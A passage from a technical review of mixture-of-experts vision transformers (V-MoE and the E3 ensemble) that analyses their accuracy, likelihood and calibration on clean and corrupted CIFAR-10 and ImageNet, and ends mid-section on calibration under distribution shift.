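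The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. Some earlier designs kept only the top K scores and then applied softmax to them. With K = 1, the remaining expert always has weight 1, so small changes to the router's scores barely affect the loss and training cannot improve the router. Applying softmax before cutting solves this, and Riquelme and colleagues found that it also worked better for larger K.

The router handles each patch separately, so different parts of one photograph can go to different experts. The CIFAR-10 tests below use images enlarged to 384×384 pixels. With 32-pixel patches, each image has 144 patches, and each patch covers less than 3×3 pixels of the original photograph.

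Without a correction, training can end up sending most patches to a few experts. Riquelme and colleagues add extra loss terms that favour balanced use, and they limit how many patches each expert can process. The limit is

K × N × P × C / E,

where N is the number of images in the batch, P the number of patches per image and C an adjustable capacity ratio. With C = 1, every expert has room for exactly an even share. If too many patches go to one expert, it skips the excess. Their information still reaches the next layer, because each block adds its output to its input. One image's prediction can therefore depend on the other images in the batch, but only if an expert overflows.

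### Many parameters, little extra computation

V-MoE usually has expert layers only near the end of the network. In the large model, which has 24 blocks, they are in blocks 22 and 24. Allingham and colleagues use this arrangement, which increases the number of parameters much more than the amount of computation. A ViT-B/16 has 100.5 million parameters and the V-MoE version has 393.3 million. The difference is almost exactly the size of 31 additional MLPs in each of two layers, at 4.7 million weights per MLP. But fine-tuning takes only 5% more arithmetic operations with K = 1 and 20% more with K = 2, because most experts are idle for any given patch.

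Routing can reduce the number of operations without making predictions faster. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (Rokah, Veress and colleagues, 2026) compared dense and routed classifier heads of similar capacity on CIFAR-10. A simple implementation of routing did not speed up prediction on modern hardware at that small scale.

A V-MoE and a ViT with the same size label use similar amounts of compute, but the V-MoE has several times as many weights. A better V-MoE score in the comparisons below could therefore come from the routing, the additional weights, or both.

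### Mixing activations instead of predictions

V-MoE and ensembles both combine the outputs of several sub-networks, but at different points. An ensemble averages its members' final predictions, weighting every member equally on every image. V-MoE sums intermediate activations, with weights that depend on the patch. The rest of the network then processes the combined vector and produces one prediction with a single softmax.

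A V-MoE has no members with their own predictions, so the limits that averaging sets on an ensemble's NLL and confidence don't apply to it. Mixing expert outputs in the last block is closer to averaging an ensemble's logits, which can produce a more confident prediction than any member makes. Nothing in the layer's design therefore lowers confidence when the chosen experts disagree, and only testing can show whether V-MoE is well calibrated.

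### The test by Allingham and colleagues

Researchers had mostly tested routed vision models on accuracy, especially with few training examples. Allingham and colleagues ran what they describe as the first evaluation of these models on uncertainty benchmarks. They compared V-MoE with ordinary ViTs and tested ensembles of both.

All the models were pre-trained on JFT-300M, which has 18,291 classes. The smallest trained for five epochs, the base and large ones for seven, and the huge one for 14. Every V-MoE had 32 experts per expert layer and used K = 2 in pre-training.

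They then fine-tuned each model on 98% of the CIFAR-10 training images, leaving 1,000 for validation, and tried four learning rates and four training lengths. The wider search also helped the ordinary ViTs, so the dense baselines were reasonably well tuned. On ImageNet, for example, it raised ViT-S/32's accuracy to 76.3%, from the 73.7% that Riquelme and colleagues had reported.

The CIFAR-10 results are means over eight random seeds, with standard errors. The CIFAR-10-C scores are averages over the 15 main corruption types at all five severities, so the ECE is an average of separate ECEs, not a single ECE computed on pooled predictions.

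### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C

The table compares V-MoE with K = 1 to the ViT of the same size (S for small, B for base, L for large). On clean CIFAR-10, the standard errors are at most 0.002 for NLL and 0.04 percentage points for error, and less than 0.0005 for ECE.

| Model | Clean NLL | Clean error | Clean ECE | CIFAR-10-C NLL | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-10-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE-S/32 | 0.059 | 1.84% | 0.006 | 0.497 ± 0.007 | 15.53 ± 0.20% | 0.066 ± 0.002 |
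| ViT-S/32 | 0.065 | 2.08% | 0.006 | 0.518 ± 0.008 | 15.04 ± 0.24% | 0.072 ± 0.002 |
| V-MoE-B/32 | 0.038 | 1.14% | 0.004 | 0.359 ± 0.008 | 11.09 ± 0.17% | 0.046 ± 0.002 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.050 | 1.38% | 0.007 | 0.330 ± 0.010 | 8.97 ± 0.19% | 0.051 ± 0.002 |
| V-MoE-B/16 | 0.030 | 0.85% | 0.003 | 0.249 ± 0.004 | 7.53 ± 0.12% | 0.030 ± 0.001 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.031 | 0.87% | 0.004 | 0.293 ± 0.009 | 7.99 ± 0.15% | 0.043 ± 0.002 |
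| V-MoE-L/32 | 0.040 | 0.86% | 0.006 | 0.290 ± 0.013 | 7.35 ± 0.22% | 0.043 ± 0.003 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.030 | 0.78% | 0.005 | 0.281 ± 0.010 | 7.28 ± 0.13% | 0.043 ± 0.002 |
| V-MoE-L/16 | 0.029 | 0.59% | 0.004 | 0.236 ± 0.011 | 6.25 ± 0.20% | 0.034 ± 0.002 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.034 | 0.69% | 0.005 | 0.325 ± 0.020 | 7.53 ± 0.40% | 0.050 ± 0.004 |

At size B/32, V-MoE has lower error, NLL and ECE than the ViT on clean images. On corrupted images its ECE is still lower, but its NLL is higher and its error is 2.1 percentage points higher, which amounts to 24% more mistakes.

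At B/32, the difference in error on corrupted data is about eight times its standard error, compared with 2.3 times for NLL and 1.8 times for ECE. V-MoE's disadvantage in error is therefore clear, but its remaining advantage could be due to chance.

The other sizes do not show this reversal. On corrupted images, V-MoE is better than the ViT on all three measures at B/16 and L/16, by more than two standard errors in each case. At L/32 the two networks score nearly the same on corrupted images, although the ViT is better on clean ones. At S/32, V-MoE has lower NLL and ECE on corrupted images but higher error. The error gap is about 1.6 standard errors and the NLL and ECE gaps are about 2, so none of them is firmly established.

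Across all ten networks, clean error predicts corrupted error fairly well. Of the 45 pairs, 39 have the same order on both sets, five change order, and one ties on corrupted images. In every pair that changes order, the clean errors are within 0.25 percentage points. Larger models generally do better on both sets, so the big differences in clean error also appear on corrupted images, but differences as small as those between a V-MoE and the matching ViT often do not.

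The standard errors measure how much the scores vary between runs, but every run uses the same 10,000 photographs, so they don't show how much the scores would change with different test images. The clean error gap at B/32 is only 24 photographs. The eight runs of a model also probably start from one pre-trained network, in which case the standard errors don't show how much another round of pre-training would change the result. The small validation set adds more noise, because a model with 1% error gets only about ten of its 1,000 images wrong, which is little evidence for choosing among 16 settings. Any of these sources of chance could explain why the comparison between V-MoE and ViT changes so irregularly from one size to the next.

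### More mistakes, or costlier ones?

NLL rises under corruption if a model makes more mistakes, becomes more confident in them, or gives less probability to the true class when it is right. Dividing NLL by the error rate helps separate the first cause from the other two. ViT-B/32 has an NLL of 0.050 and an error rate of 1.38% on clean images, and 0.330 and 8.97% on corrupted ones. The ratio barely changes, from 3.6 to 3.7, so nearly all the rise in NLL goes with the increase in mistakes.

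| Size | V-MoE clean | V-MoE CIFAR-10-C | ViT clean | ViT CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/32 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| B/32 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| B/16 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| L/32 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| L/16 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

None of these networks has a much higher ratio of NLL to error on corrupted images than on clean ones, and for three of them the ratio is clearly lower. This may be partly because some of the few clean images that an L/16 model gets wrong have doubtful labels, and its confident predictions on them add a lot to NLL. Correct predictions also add to NLL, and add more when corruption lowers the model's confidence, so the ratio is not exactly the average NLL of a wrong prediction.

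At B/32, V-MoE makes 24% more mistakes than the ViT on CIFAR-10-C, but its NLL per mistake is 12% lower. The net effect is a 9% higher NLL.

The lower ratio fits V-MoE's lower ECE. If both networks are overconfident in every bin, each one's mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. This gives 0.993 for both on clean images, and 0.935 for V-MoE and 0.961 for the ViT on corrupted images. V-MoE lost more accuracy than the ViT, but its confidence fell by a larger fraction of the accuracy it lost, so its calibration error is smaller even though it is less accurate.

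### Using more experts per patch

On CIFAR-10-C, the smallest V-MoE model is worse calibrated with more experts per patch, although adding experts might seem to make it more like an ensemble and so better calibrated. The table gives NLL, error and ECE for V-MoE with one, two and four experts per patch.

| Size | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S/32 | 0.497 / 15.53% / 0.066 | 0.514 / 15.48% / 0.076 | 0.536 / 15.64% / 0.084 |
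| B/32 | 0.359 / 11.09% / 0.046 | 0.405 / 11.30% / 0.063 | 0.410 / 11.29% / 0.066 |
| B/16 | 0.249 / 7.53% / 0.030 | 0.303 / 8.08% / 0.047 | 0.266 / 7.55% / 0.040 |
| L/32 | 0.290 / 7.35% / 0.043 | 0.325 / 8.05% / 0.048 | 0.295 / 7.63% / 0.044 |
| L/16 | 0.236 / 6.25% / 0.034 | 0.220 / 6.17% / 0.032 | 0.278 / 7.71% / 0.043 |

At S/32, error stays near 15.5% for every K, while ECE rises from 0.066 at K = 1 to 0.076 at K = 2 and 0.084 at K = 4. The changes in error are well within the standard errors, but the rise in ECE from K = 1 to K = 4 is about four times its standard error. If the model is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on corrupted images rises from 0.91 to 0.93. NLL also rises, since the model is more confident in about the same number of mistakes. B/32 shows a similar pattern, although most of the increase comes between K = 1 and K = 2.

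Results for the larger models are less regular. K = 2 has the highest error and ECE at B/16 and L/32, but the lowest at L/16, where K = 4 is clearly the worst. In all three cases, the value of K with the highest corrupted error also has the highest clean error. At B/16, for example, clean error is 0.97% with K = 2, against 0.85% and 0.79% with the other two values. So these irregularities probably come from fine-tuning runs that went less well overall, and are weak evidence of how K affects robustness.

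On corrupted images, K = 1 has the lowest NLL and ECE at every size except L/16, where the difference from K = 2 is within the standard errors. K = 1 also requires the least computation. At B/32, K = 4 takes 46% more operations.

Allingham and colleagues advise caution about the effect of K, because all their V-MoE models were pre-trained with K = 2. Riquelme and colleagues found that changing K between pre-training and fine-tuning gave worse results. But this effect should favour K = 2, so it doesn't easily explain why K = 1 usually did better on CIFAR-10-C.

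### ImageNet gives a different picture

On ImageNet, V-MoE's advantage in accuracy comes with worse calibration. The table shows clean results for K = 1, including the huge model, H/14.

| Size | V-MoE NLL | ViT NLL | V-MoE error | ViT error | V-MoE ECE | ViT ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/32 | 0.834 | 0.907 | 21.43% | 23.69% | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| B/32 | 0.642 | 0.688 | 16.90% | 18.65% | 0.029 | 0.022 |
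| B/16 | 0.533 | 0.565 | 14.33% | 15.70% | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| L/32 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 15.10% | 15.38% | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| L/16 | 0.464 | 0.473 | 12.91% | 13.37% | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| H/14 | 0.426 | 0.426 | 11.81% | 11.99% | 0.026 | 0.023 |

The ViT has lower ECE at every size, but V-MoE has lower error at every size and lower NLL at four of the six. The NLL gap at L/32 is within the standard errors, and the error gap at H/14 is just under two standard errors. Allingham and colleagues call V-MoE's poorer ECE surprising, given its generally better NLL.

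V-MoE can have lower NLL but higher ECE because NLL also includes refinement, which reflects how well a model separates the classes. V-MoE raises accuracy by 1.8 points and, if both B/32 networks are overconfident at every confidence level, raises mean confidence by 2.5 points. The additional overconfidence increases NLL, but better class separation reduces it by more. Temperature scaling might remove much of the difference in ECE. The paper's main comparisons use unscaled models, but it cites earlier evidence that scaling makes ECE more consistent between model sizes.

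On ImageNet-C, the ViT mostly loses its advantage in ECE. Both B/32 networks have an ECE of 0.045, and V-MoE has a slightly lower ECE at B/16 and L/16. The ViT is still clearly better at L/32, with 0.038 against 0.046, and slightly better at H/14. V-MoE has the lower NLL at every size up to L/16, although the gap at L/32 is within the standard errors. The two H/14 networks have almost the same NLL and error.

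At B/32, V-MoE's error is 3.3 points lower than the ViT's on ImageNet-C (34.7% against 38.0%) but 2.1 points higher on CIFAR-10-C. Both tests use the same two designs, pre-training data and corruption types, so the reversal depends on something about the dataset or the fine-tuning, rather than a general weakness of routing at this size.

NLL per error also behaves differently, rising from 3.7 on clean ImageNet to 4.4 on ImageNet-C for ViT-B/32, and from 3.8 to 4.5 for V-MoE-B/32. Most of the rise in NLL still comes from more errors, but NLL per error also grows by about a fifth.

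V-MoE's advantage over the ViT also shrinks with model size on ImageNet-A, a natural shift made up of newly collected photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. At B/32, V-MoE has an error of 82.5% and the ViT 87.0%, but at H/14 V-MoE is worse, with 50.2% against 47.0%.

### Ranking images by uncertainty

ECE measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but some uses only need confidence to rank images correctly. Allingham and colleagues tested this ranking by showing the CIFAR-10 models images from other datasets, such as CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN, and measuring how well the models' uncertainty separated them from CIFAR-10 test images. V-MoE-B/32 was more uncertain about a random CIFAR-100 image than about a random CIFAR-10 test image with probability 0.981, compared with 0.972 for ViT-B/32. V-MoE also did better at the other sizes except L/32, where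 the two were about equal on CIFAR-100 and the ViT was better on photographs of scenes.

Allingham and colleagues compare this with the ImageNet results and suggest that ViT is better at the scale of its uncertainty and V-MoE at the relative order. A single temperature can correct the scale afterwards but can do little about a poor order. However, recognising a picture of an unknown class is a different task from knowing when a corrupted picture is hard to classify. V-MoE-B/32 did better than the ViT at the first task but had a higher NLL on CIFAR-10-C.

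### Few recent tests

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test routed vision models on corrupted images, and the closest ones do not repeat the comparison of NLL, error and ECE against a dense network. Most of the evidence on V-MoE's calibration under corruption therefore still dates from 2022.

*Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (Nguyen-Nhat, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tests a routed version of the Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows. The routed model has 280 million parameters, 16 experts per expert layer and K = 2. The paper's modification, SymphonySMoE, keeps a running table of how often each pair of experts is selected together. It multiplies the router's weights by this table before picking the top two experts, so an expert gets a higher weight if its usual partners also have high weights.

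The change barely affected clean ImageNet accuracy, which rose from 75.4% to 75.6%. The mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 74.3% to 73.6%. At the highest severity, mean accuracy over the 15 corruption types rose from 23.0% to 24.0%. Accuracy rose most on impulse noise, from 13.7% to 17.6%, but fell on fog, from 32.8% to 28.9%. The study reports no NLL or ECE for these tests. It compares the two routed networks only with each other, so it shows that the routing rule can affect robustness, but not whether routing itself helps or hurts.

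*Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues, 2025) does measure calibration, but its mixture is closer to an ensemble than to V-MoE. The experts are two complete networks that label every pixel of a road scene, one trained on urban scenes and the other on highways. A small gating network gives each expert a weight for each image, and the mixture is the weighted average of their predicted probabilities. For any one image, the mixture's NLL is at most the weighted mean of the experts' NLLs, again by Jensen's inequality.

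On road scenes that were neither urban nor highway, the mixtures had better ECE, NLL and Brier scores than a single network or a plain average of the two experts. When Pavlitska and colleagues applied 19 types of corruption to the urban and highway test images, the mixture's confident predictions were more often right than those of the other models, and its mistakes more often had high uncertainty. The plain average is a weak baseline here because each of its members saw only half of the training data, whereas every member of a deep ensemble trains on all of it.

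Pavlitska and colleagues measured how evenly the gate spread its weight over the two experts, which could indicate uncertainty about where to send an image. The spread was almost the same on unfamiliar road scenes as on familiar ones, so it gave little warning. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why sparse routing might filter out noise, but its experiments use synthetic data and language tasks, not corrupted photographs.

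## Ensembles built inside a routed model

A V-MoE mixes its experts inside the network and makes a single prediction. If this mixing gave the same benefit as averaging the predictions of separate models, an ensemble of several V-MoEs would do little better than one. Allingham and colleagues tested this, then built the efficient ensemble of experts (E3), which needs less compute because its members share most of one network.

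### Averaging several V-MoEs

One study compared ensembles of one, two and four V-MoEs with ensembles of ordinary ViTs of the same sizes. Averaging helped both kinds of network about equally on most measures, including NLL, ECE and performance under shift. The main exception was S/32, where larger ensembles sometimes had worse ECE. The gains were also less regular on ImageNet-C.

Averaging networks lowers NLL more than increasing the number of experts per patch (K) does for a similar increase in computation. For a V-MoE-B/32 on ImageNet, raising K from one to eight roughly doubles the computation and lowers NLL from 0.642 to 0.635. Averaging two networks with K = 1 also doubles the computation, but lowers NLL to 0.620. Small increases in K add little computation, though, and in a test on S/32, raising K first and then adding ensemble members gave a greater gain per operation.

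In a further experiment, Allingham and colleagues divided a fixed total of 32 experts per layer among separate networks. With K = 1, one B/32 network with 32 experts had an NLL of 0.642 and an ECE of 0.029 on ImageNet. Two networks with 16 experts each reached 0.588 and 0.015, and four with eight each reached 0.577 and 0.017. The individual networks got worse as they lost experts, but averaging more than made up for it. This suggested dividing the experts of a single network among the members of an ensemble.

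### E3, step by step

E3 has the same weights as a V-MoE and uses them differently from the first expert layer onwards:

1. The image passes once through the early blocks, which contain no experts.
2. Just before the first expert layer, the model makes M copies of every patch's vector.
3. The E experts in each expert layer form M groups of E/M. Copy m goes only to group m, where a router picks K experts for it.
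4. The copies continue separately through the remaining blocks. They use the same attention layers and the same ordinary MLPs, but different experts.
5. The same final classifier turns each copy into a list of class probabilities, and the model averages the M lists.

In an expert layer, the output for copy m of a patch is

Σ_{e in group m} g_e(h_m) · MLP_e(h_m), where g(h_m) = top_K(softmax(W_m h_m + ε)).

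W_m contains the rows of the V-MoE's router matrix that belong to group m, so the softmax runs only over the experts in that group.

The earlier routing example had four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. An ordinary V-MoE with K = 2 would use the first two, with weights of 0.64 and 0.24. In E3 with two groups and K = 1, the first copy can go only to expert 1 or 2, and it goes to expert 1 with weight 0.73. The second can go only to expert 3 or 4, and it goes to expert 3, also with weight 0.73. Both models use two experts for the patch, but E3 sends the second copy to an expert that the V-MoE would not have used, so the copies then differ and their predictions can too.

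Because no new weights are needed, fine-tuning can start from an ordinary pre-trained V-MoE. The division into groups is arbitrary, and the scores barely changed when Allingham and colleagues shuffled the pre-trained experts before dividing them. The training loss is the average of the members' cross-entropies rather than the cross-entropy of their averaged prediction, which had generalized worse in earlier work on other ensembles.

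### Where the saving comes from

A two-member ensemble runs two complete networks, while E3 runs most of its network only once. In the large model, the first expert layer is in block 22 of 24, so E3 with M = 2 runs the first 21 blocks once and the last three twice, for 27 block computations instead of 48.

The saving depends on how much of the network comes before the first expert layer. The table compares the computation for fine-tuning E3 (M = 2, K = 1) with that for one V-MoE with K = 1 and for an ensemble of two.

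| Size | Blocks | Blocks E3 runs twice | Compared with one V-MoE | Compared with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/32 | 8 | 3 | 41% more | 29% less |
| B/32 and B/16 | 12 | 3 | 29% more | 36% less |
| L/32 and L/16 | 24 | 3 | 15% more | 43% less |

The huge model has five expert layers instead of two, so its copies start earlier, and E3 costs 32% more than one V-MoE.

E3 also saves memory. It has 393 million weights, the same as one V-MoE-B/16 network, while two such networks have 787 million. It needs somewhat more memory for intermediate results, about 12.5% more in the large model.

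### Scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C

Every method in the main comparison uses two experts per patch. E3 has two copies with one expert each, the ensemble has two V-MoEs with K = 1, and the single V-MoE has K = 2. The ensemble's members start from the same pre-trained network and differ only in fine-tuning. Each cell lists NLL, error and ECE on clean CIFAR-10.

| Size | E3 | Ensemble of two | V-MoE, K = 2 |
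|---|---|---|---|
| S/32 | 0.060 / 1.92% / 0.003 | 0.056 / 1.75% / 0.005 | 0.058 / 1.80% / 0.007 |
| B/32 | 0.041 / 1.11% / 0.004 | 0.036 / 1.07% / 0.003 | 0.042 / 1.11% / 0.006 |
| B/16 | 0.036 / 0.84% / 0.005 | 0.030 / 0.81% / 0.003 | 0.040 / 0.97% / 0.006 |
| L/32 | 0.026 / 0.69% / 0.003 | 0.034 / 0.81% / 0.005 | 0.042 / 0.90% / 0.006 |
| L/16 | 0.022 / 0.55% / 0.003 | 0.026 / 0.59% / 0.004 | 0.028 / 0.61% / 0.004 |

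The next table gives the same scores on CIFAR-10-C. It also repeats the scores of the single V-MoE with K = 1, because the ensemble averages networks of that kind.

| Size | E3 | Ensemble of two | V-MoE, K = 2 | V-MoE, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/32 | 0.476 / 15.30% / 0.049 | 0.491 / 15.42% / 0.064 | 0.514 / 15.48% / 0.076 | 0.497 / 15.53% / 0.066 |
| B/32 | 0.340 / 10.01% / 0.040 | 0.345 / 10.87% / 0.042 | 0.405 / 11.30% / 0.063 | 0.359 / 11.09% / 0.046 |
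| B/16 | 0.295 / 8.28% / 0.038 | 0.247 / 7.60% / 0.028 | 0.303 / 8.08% / 0.047 | 0.249 / 7.53% / 0.030 |
| L/32 | 0.246 / 7.01% / 0.033 | 0.252 / 7.00% / 0.032 | 0.325 / 8.05% / 0.048 | 0.290 / 7.35% / 0.043 |
| L/16 | 0.198 / 5.65% / 0.027 | 0.227 / 6.18% / 0.032 | 0.220 / 6.17% / 0.032 | 0.236 / 6.25% / 0.034 |

At S/32, E3 has the highest NLL on clean images (0.060, against 0.056 for the ensemble and 0.058 for the V-MoE) but the lowest on corrupted images (0.476, against 0.491 and 0.514). Someone choosing by clean NLL or clean error would pick the ensemble.

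The three models are almost equally accurate on the corrupted images, so E3's advantage there comes mostly from lower confidence. If all three are overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence is about 0.90 for E3, 0.91 for the ensemble and 0.92 for the V-MoE. E3 and the ensemble differ by about seven standard errors in ECE but only about two in NLL, so the reversal in NLL is less certain than the difference in calibration.

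The result is reversed at B/16, where the ensemble beats E3 on all three corrupted scores by three to five standard errors. The ensemble needs 75% more computation than the V-MoE with K = 2, compared with 13% more for E3. But the single V-MoE with K = 1 does almost as well as the ensemble with half the computation, and it beats E3 on all three corrupted scores while using less computation. At this size, neither form of averaging was worth the extra computation on CIFAR-10-C.

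Compared with the V-MoE with K = 1, averaging two networks lowered corrupted NLL by 13% at L/32, but by only 1% to 4% at the other four sizes. The gains at S/32, B/32 and B/16 are much larger relative to the V-MoE with K = 2, partly because K = 2 does worse than K = 1 on corrupted images.

E3 and the ensemble score about the same on corrupted images at L/32. At L/16, E3 has better averages on all three scores, but by less than two standard errors. At B/32, their NLL and ECE are similar and E3 has clearly lower error, but the ordinary ViT-B/32 has lower error than either, at 8.97%. Averaging reduced V-MoE's weakness at this size but did not remove it.

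Allingham and colleagues also tested larger versions with four experts per patch, E3 with K = 2 and an ensemble of four V-MoEs. Going from two to four networks lowered the ensemble's corrupted NLL by only 0.005 to 0.020 and doubled its computation. E3 improved at every size except L/16, where its corrupted NLL rose from 0.198 to 0.247. At B/32, its error fell to 9.44%, close to the ViT's.

### Why the copies need separate experts

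E3 changes a V-MoE by copying the vectors and dividing the experts. Allingham and colleagues tested each change alone, on ImageNet with B/32 models. They measured disagreement between members by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over the images of Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k), where p_k and q_k are the probabilities that two members give to class k. It is zero when the two members give the same probabilities for every image.

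| Model | NLL | Error | ECE | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3, M = 2, K = 2 | 0.612 | 16.49% | 0.013 | 0.198 |
| V-MoE, K = 4 | 0.636 | 16.70% | 0.034 | – |
| Groups without copies | 0.640 | 16.72% | 0.034 | – |
| Copies without groups | 0.637 | 16.74% | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| E3 with 8 shared experts | 0.627 | 16.67% | 0.021 | 0.122 |
| E3 with 16 shared experts | 0.639 | 16.82% | 0.030 | 0.077 |
| Separate prediction per expert, K = 4 | 0.645 | 17.39% | 0.021 | 0.011 |

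Dividing the experts without copying the vectors still gives a single prediction and scores no better than the V-MoE. Copying without dividing gives two predictions, but both copies can go to the same experts, so the predictions are nearly identical. Raising the router's random noise to two or four times its usual level increased the divergence between them only to 0.001 and 0.002, respectively, and did not improve the scores.

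In other versions, the two groups share some experts. With eight shared, for example, each member has 12 experts of its own and 20 in total. As the overlap grows, the members disagree less and ECE rises from 0.013 to about 0.03, close to that of the single V-MoE. NLL also rises, but error changes by only about 0.3 percentage points. Keeping the experts separate therefore improves calibration and likelihood much more than accuracy.

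The last row of the table comes from a simpler design that produces several predictions without copies or groups. It makes one prediction from the output of each of the K chosen experts in the last expert layer and averages the predictions, instead of adding up the outputs. Compared with the V-MoE, this improved ECE but raised the error at every K tested. NLL was slightly lower than the V-MoE's with K = 2 (0.636 against 0.638), but higher with K = 4 (0.645 against 0.636) and K = 8 (0.650 against 0.635). Each expert alone predicts poorly, perhaps because the experts had learned to contribute to a sum. Choosing by ECE alone would favor this design over the V-MoE, although it makes more mistakes.

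### Weak members that disagree

The scores of the separate members show how E3 can match an ensemble while using fewer resources. The table covers two-member models based on B/32, tested on ImageNet. Allingham and colleagues adapted BatchEnsemble and MIMO, the less resource-intensive ensembles described earlier, to a ViT and a V-MoE.

| Model | Members' NLL | Averaged NLL | Members' ECE | Averaged ECE | KL |
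|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3, K = 1 | 0.671, 0.683 | 0.622 | 0.038, 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.217 |
| Two V-MoEs, same pre-training | 0.642, 0.643 | 0.620 | 0.030, 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.073 |
| Two V-MoEs, separate pre-training | 0.640, 0.645 | 0.588 | 0.030, 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.214 |
| BatchEnsemble ViT | 0.693, 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.025, 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| MIMO V-MoE | 0.636, 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.028, 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

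E3's members are worse than complete V-MoEs, as expected, since each has only half the experts. But they disagree about three times as much as two V-MoEs with the same pre-training. Averaging therefore lowers NLL by 0.055 for E3 and by 0.022 for the ensemble of those two V-MoEs, which leaves them with almost the same NLL. Two separately pre-trained V-MoEs gain as much from averaging as E3 does, but their members are better, and their ensemble has a much lower NLL.

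BatchEnsemble members share nearly all their weights and disagree little. MIMO, which was designed for residual networks, failed completely because its outputs were practically the same. It also failed on an ordinary ViT, so routing was not the cause. Allingham and colleagues suggest that attention layers are bad at separating several images that share one input.

The table also shows why the two-member ensemble gained so little on CIFAR-10-C. Its members share a pre-trained network, so they tend to make the same mistakes. On ImageNet and ImageNet-C, such members disagreed least at B/16, where averaging also brought the smallest gain on CIFAR-10-C.

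More members do not always reduce error. With M = 4 and K = 1, each E3 member has only eight experts, and on ImageNet the error rose from 16.70% to 16.99% while ECE fell from 0.018 to 0.013. One suspected cause was that the V-MoEs were pre-trained with K = 2, but starting from a network pre-trained with K = 4 lowered the four-member model's error only to 16.93%, so this explains little of the increase. Another possible cause is that every group must relearn some specialisms, and smaller groups have less room for them.

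### Under corruption on ImageNet

E3's advantage over the ensemble in corrupted NLL at S/32 does not carry over to ImageNet-C, where the ensemble of two has a lower average error than E3 at all six sizes and a lower NLL at every size except H/14. E3 has the lower ECE at four sizes. At B/32, E3 is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.022 against 0.032, but the ensemble has a lower NLL (1.510 against 1.532) and a lower error (33.8% against 34.7%).

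Strong disagreement between ensemble members can also lower confidence too far. Going from two separately pre-trained V-MoEs at B/32 to four raised ECE on ImageNet-C from 0.022 to 0.036, although NLL improved from 1.430 to 1.357 and error fell from 32.4% to 30.9%. The larger ensemble is probably underconfident even on corrupted images. Among V-MoEs that shared their pre-training, going from two members to four lowered ECE from 0.032 to 0.027.

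E3 is better calibrated, but its uncertainty is not always better at separating CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. On this test it scored 0.957 at S/32, compared with 0.967 for both the ensemble and the single V-MoE. At the large sizes it did slightly better than both.

### One research group, and later work

All the E3 results above come from one group, mostly at Google. Allingham and colleagues published the final version of the paper in 2022, and the networks date from 2021 and 2022. JFT-300M is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the pre-training, but the group released its code and an E3-S/32 trained from scratch on ImageNet. That model had an error of 23.8% and an NLL of 1.42, against 24.5% and 1.48 for a V-MoE with K = 2. E3 may not depend on huge pre-training sets, but this small test used three runs per model and included no corrupted images.

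The E3 runs on ImageNet started from several pre-trained networks, so their standard errors include some of the variation due to pre-training. If the CIFAR-10 runs did too, they are somewhat stronger evidence than eight fine-tuning runs from a single network would be. Even so, E3 and the ensemble differ by only 17 misclassified photographs on clean CIFAR-10 at S/32.

Later work on ensembles inside routed models has mostly focused on language, and the closest successors do not repeat the CIFAR-10-C comparison. *Variational Routing* (2026) learns a probability distribution over either the router's scores or the selection of experts. This improved calibration on familiar tasks for less than 1% more computation, but all the tests used multiple-choice questions. *MoEs Are Stronger than You Think*, from Apple, adds controlled randomness to the routing of an existing language model without further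 training. It samples several sets of experts for each token (a word or part of a word) and combines their outputs. In Allingham and colleagues' vision models, extra routing noise produced almost no disagreement. This may be because those models have only two expert layers near the end, which leaves few places for the noise to act.

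## Why routing can lose calibration when the data change

On CIFAR-10-C, V-MoE had a lower ECE than the matching ViT at four of five sizes and the same ECE at the fifth, so those scores give no sign that routing harms calibration. Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, nevertheless argue that some routed models can lose calibration when the mix of inputs changes, even if every expert is calibrated to begin with. They consider mixtures in which each expert makes its own prediction and the model averages these predictions:

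f(x) = Σ_k r_k(x) · f_k(x).

Here f_k(x) is the probability expert k predicts for image x, and r_k(x) is the weight the router gives that expert. The weights sum to 1. The proofs cover two-class problems, but the same reasoning applies to the confidence of a model with more classes.

### One expert per image

With hard routing, the router gives all the weight to one expert. The argument that calibration survives has four steps:

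1. Each image goes to a single expert, so the model's confidence is that expert's confidence.
2. Each expert is calibrated on the images it receives. When its confidence is p, it is right on a share p of them.
3. The shift changes how many images each expert receives, but not how often an expert is right at a given confidence.
4. Among all the images with confidence p, every expert is therefore still right on a share p, and so is the model as a whole.

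Suppose one expert handles animals and another handles vehicles, and each is right on 80% of the images to which it gives confidence 0.80. If the data change from half vehicles to 90% vehicles, the model is still right on 80% of the images with confidence 0.80.

The third step is restrictive. If the animal expert gives confidence 0.80 to equally large groups of horses and cats, and gets 90% of the horses and 70% of the cats right, it is calibrated on the two groups together. A shift towards cats would break its calibration, although the routing works exactly as before. Hard routing protects the model only against changes in the share of images each expert receives, not against changes in the mix of images within that share.

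### Several experts per image

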